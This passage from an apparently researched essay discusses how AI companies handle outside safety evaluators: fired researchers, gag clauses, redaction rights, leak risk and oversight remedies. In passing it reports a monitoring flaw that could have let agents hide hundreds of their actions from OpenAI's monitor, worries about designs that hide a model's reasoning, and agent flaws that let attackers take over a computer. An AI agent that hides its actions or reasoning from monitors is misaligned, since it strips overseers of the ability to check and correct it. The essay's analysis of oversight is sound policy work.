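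All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

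Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

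Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may not be able to say exactly what it thinks leaked without spreading it further. The researchers can't easily prove that they kept a secret, particularly if some of the relevant messages no longer exist. Korbak defends disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Such messages protect a secret if someone steals a phone, but they also delete evidence that could clear an honest employee.

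Whoever is right, the dismissals may make scrutiny harder. In an open letter covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where they stood. Evaluators learn much of what they know by asking employees, so if employees say less, evaluators will learn less even if their formal access stays the same. Korbak wants clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors. These would also help OpenAI, which could name the rule an employee had broken without revealing the secret.

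### Contracts that forbid criticism

A confidentiality agreement already covers hazardous information and trade secrets, so adding a non-disparagement clause does little more to protect them. The clause restricts criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts, and its main additional benefit to the employer is protection from embarrassment.

Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain began to object to such a clause in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC on 21 October that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had just left, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he complained formally about it in September and says nothing changed.

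Current employees then found the clause in their own contracts. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two of them, who said the restriction stopped them from speaking publicly about what AI might do. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one told the newspaper that staff are often the public's only source of information about possible harms.

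Google told its staff on 30 October that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November it said it had removed the lifetime restriction from new employees' contracts. Existing contracts haven't changed, and Google didn't say whether it would amend them. It also said staff could take concerns to senior leaders. The promise not to enforce the clause helps, but managers might later withdraw it, so a researcher who wants to criticise the company would be safer with a changed contract.

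British law already limits such clauses. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement with an employer to the extent that it would prevent a "protected disclosure", a report in the public interest about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought its purpose was to intimidate people. That may not have been the purpose, but a clause can silence people who can't afford to test its validity in court.

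DeepMind has also used non-compete clauses, which delay employees from joining a rival after they leave. In TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, the company says it uses them selectively because its work is sensitive, while a former employee complains that a year is "forever in AI". These clauses are hard on employees, but they are temporary and address the risk that employees will take secrets to a competitor.

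American companies have faced similar complaints. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up his shares in the company to remain free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as part of his plan to pace AI development, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The sources said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

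Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

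On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

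Anthropic has two lower levels of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is doing a narrower review and needs permission to publish it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period makes sense, but the evaluators with the least access to secrets also have the least freedom to publish.

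OpenAI allowed less openness in a pilot with METR and Redwood. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Staff accompanied them, and their laptops never left the premises. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

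The pilot found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details while the flaw existed. It has since told the evaluators that it repaired every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, though they haven't verified this. If the repairs work, the risk of misuse is a weaker reason to keep the rest of the report secret.

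METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after flagging gaps in the data, they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time. A European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

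OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report on the attack. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Evaluators who have the right to publish still face this pressure, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to host the next investigation.

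On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps misunderstandings in casual conversation from being published as findings, but it could also greatly limit what Apollo can report about architecture. If an engineer warned Apollo that a new design hides a model's reasoning, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Unless Apollo could find the hidden reasoning itself, it could tell the public only that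 OpenAI had refused and how this limited its conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI calls the agreements only the first phase, so it may still give evaluators more access.

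### The risk that evaluators leak

The companies have reason to worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Few organisations can do this work, and each tends to serve several competitors. For a report covering February and March 2026, METR examined internal models and private evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even an honest evaluator who has seen one company's architecture might help another by asking about a method that the second company hadn't considered.

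Evaluators also change jobs, as Greenblatt did when he moved to METR, and attackers can target their employers. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

This risk is more serious when fewer people already know the secret. In the earlier example, each employee had a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. If 200 employees know it, adding six equally reliable evaluators raises the yearly risk of a leak from 63% to 64%. If only 20 know it, adding them raises the risk from 9.5% to about 12%.

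If each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the six evaluators would raise the risk to about 73% in the larger group and to more than a third in the smaller one. The companies' argument is therefore much stronger for a closely held secret than for one that hundreds of engineers know.

AI companies have discussed having employees watch outside evaluators and banning evaluators from working for two AI companies at once. Observers could catch an evaluator copying a design, but they would also discourage employees from speaking frankly. METR has asked for private staff interviews partly for this reason. The ban would increase the number of qualified evaluators needed and make it harder to compare companies. Companies could apply it only to evaluators who had seen an architecture, and end it after a few months.

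### Letting out the warning without the secret

The main remedies differ in what they let out and who controls it:

| Remedy | What gets out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators decide their own conclusions | A judgement, perhaps with little of the evidence | The evaluators, within the access they get |
| Marked redactions | The fact that something is missing | The company |
| A second reviewer for redactions | An opinion on whether the company should have removed it | The reviewer |
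| Protected reporting channels | An employee's concern | The employee, within legal limits |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | The evidence, but only to officials | The government |

An evaluator who controls her conclusions could write, without explaining a model's architecture, that the model may do much of its reasoning out of sight. METR had roughly this freedom in its report on the four companies. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) says they had no editorial control. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

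Marked redactions let readers see how much is missing, though a blacked-out paragraph under the heading "Architecture" also gives rivals a hint. If the redactions had a review date, like those on Navaie's disclosure ladder, the company would have to justify them again later.

Few outsiders can judge a redaction, because they can't see what was removed, but a reviewer with the full report can. METR did this for an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage its work. METR (2025) compared the public and private versions and found the redactions justified on balance. In its review of a similar report on a later model, METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

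METR now writes its own reports from inside Anthropic, so it is a party to any dispute about what Anthropic removes from them. Another evaluator, or a retired judge with a technical adviser, would be a better referee. Courts do something similar when a judge reads a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side can see it.

Protected channels are for employees who learn something that the evaluators don't. Britain's whistleblowing law covers reports about crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety, among other things. A researcher who believed that her company was about to use an unreadable model might struggle to show that her report qualified, since building such a model isn't generally illegal. She could argue that it endangers people, but would need reasonable grounds for her belief. The law also protects reports to an employer or an official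 body more readily than reports to a newspaper. A channel for AI could let her show the design to a cleared official without first proving that someone had broken the law.

A confidential report to a regulator could contain the whole architecture, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely on a vague summary. The nearest existing arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to one of the company's agents. The centre found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI could fix them without first making the details public. But the centre isn't a regulator and can't order a company to open its systems. The White House accord that the leading companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to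 do it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks and, like METR, keep most of what they learn confidential. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and its regulator can order it to change a dangerous practice. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can warn the public about a model it considers unsafe, but it can't make Anthropic stop using the model.
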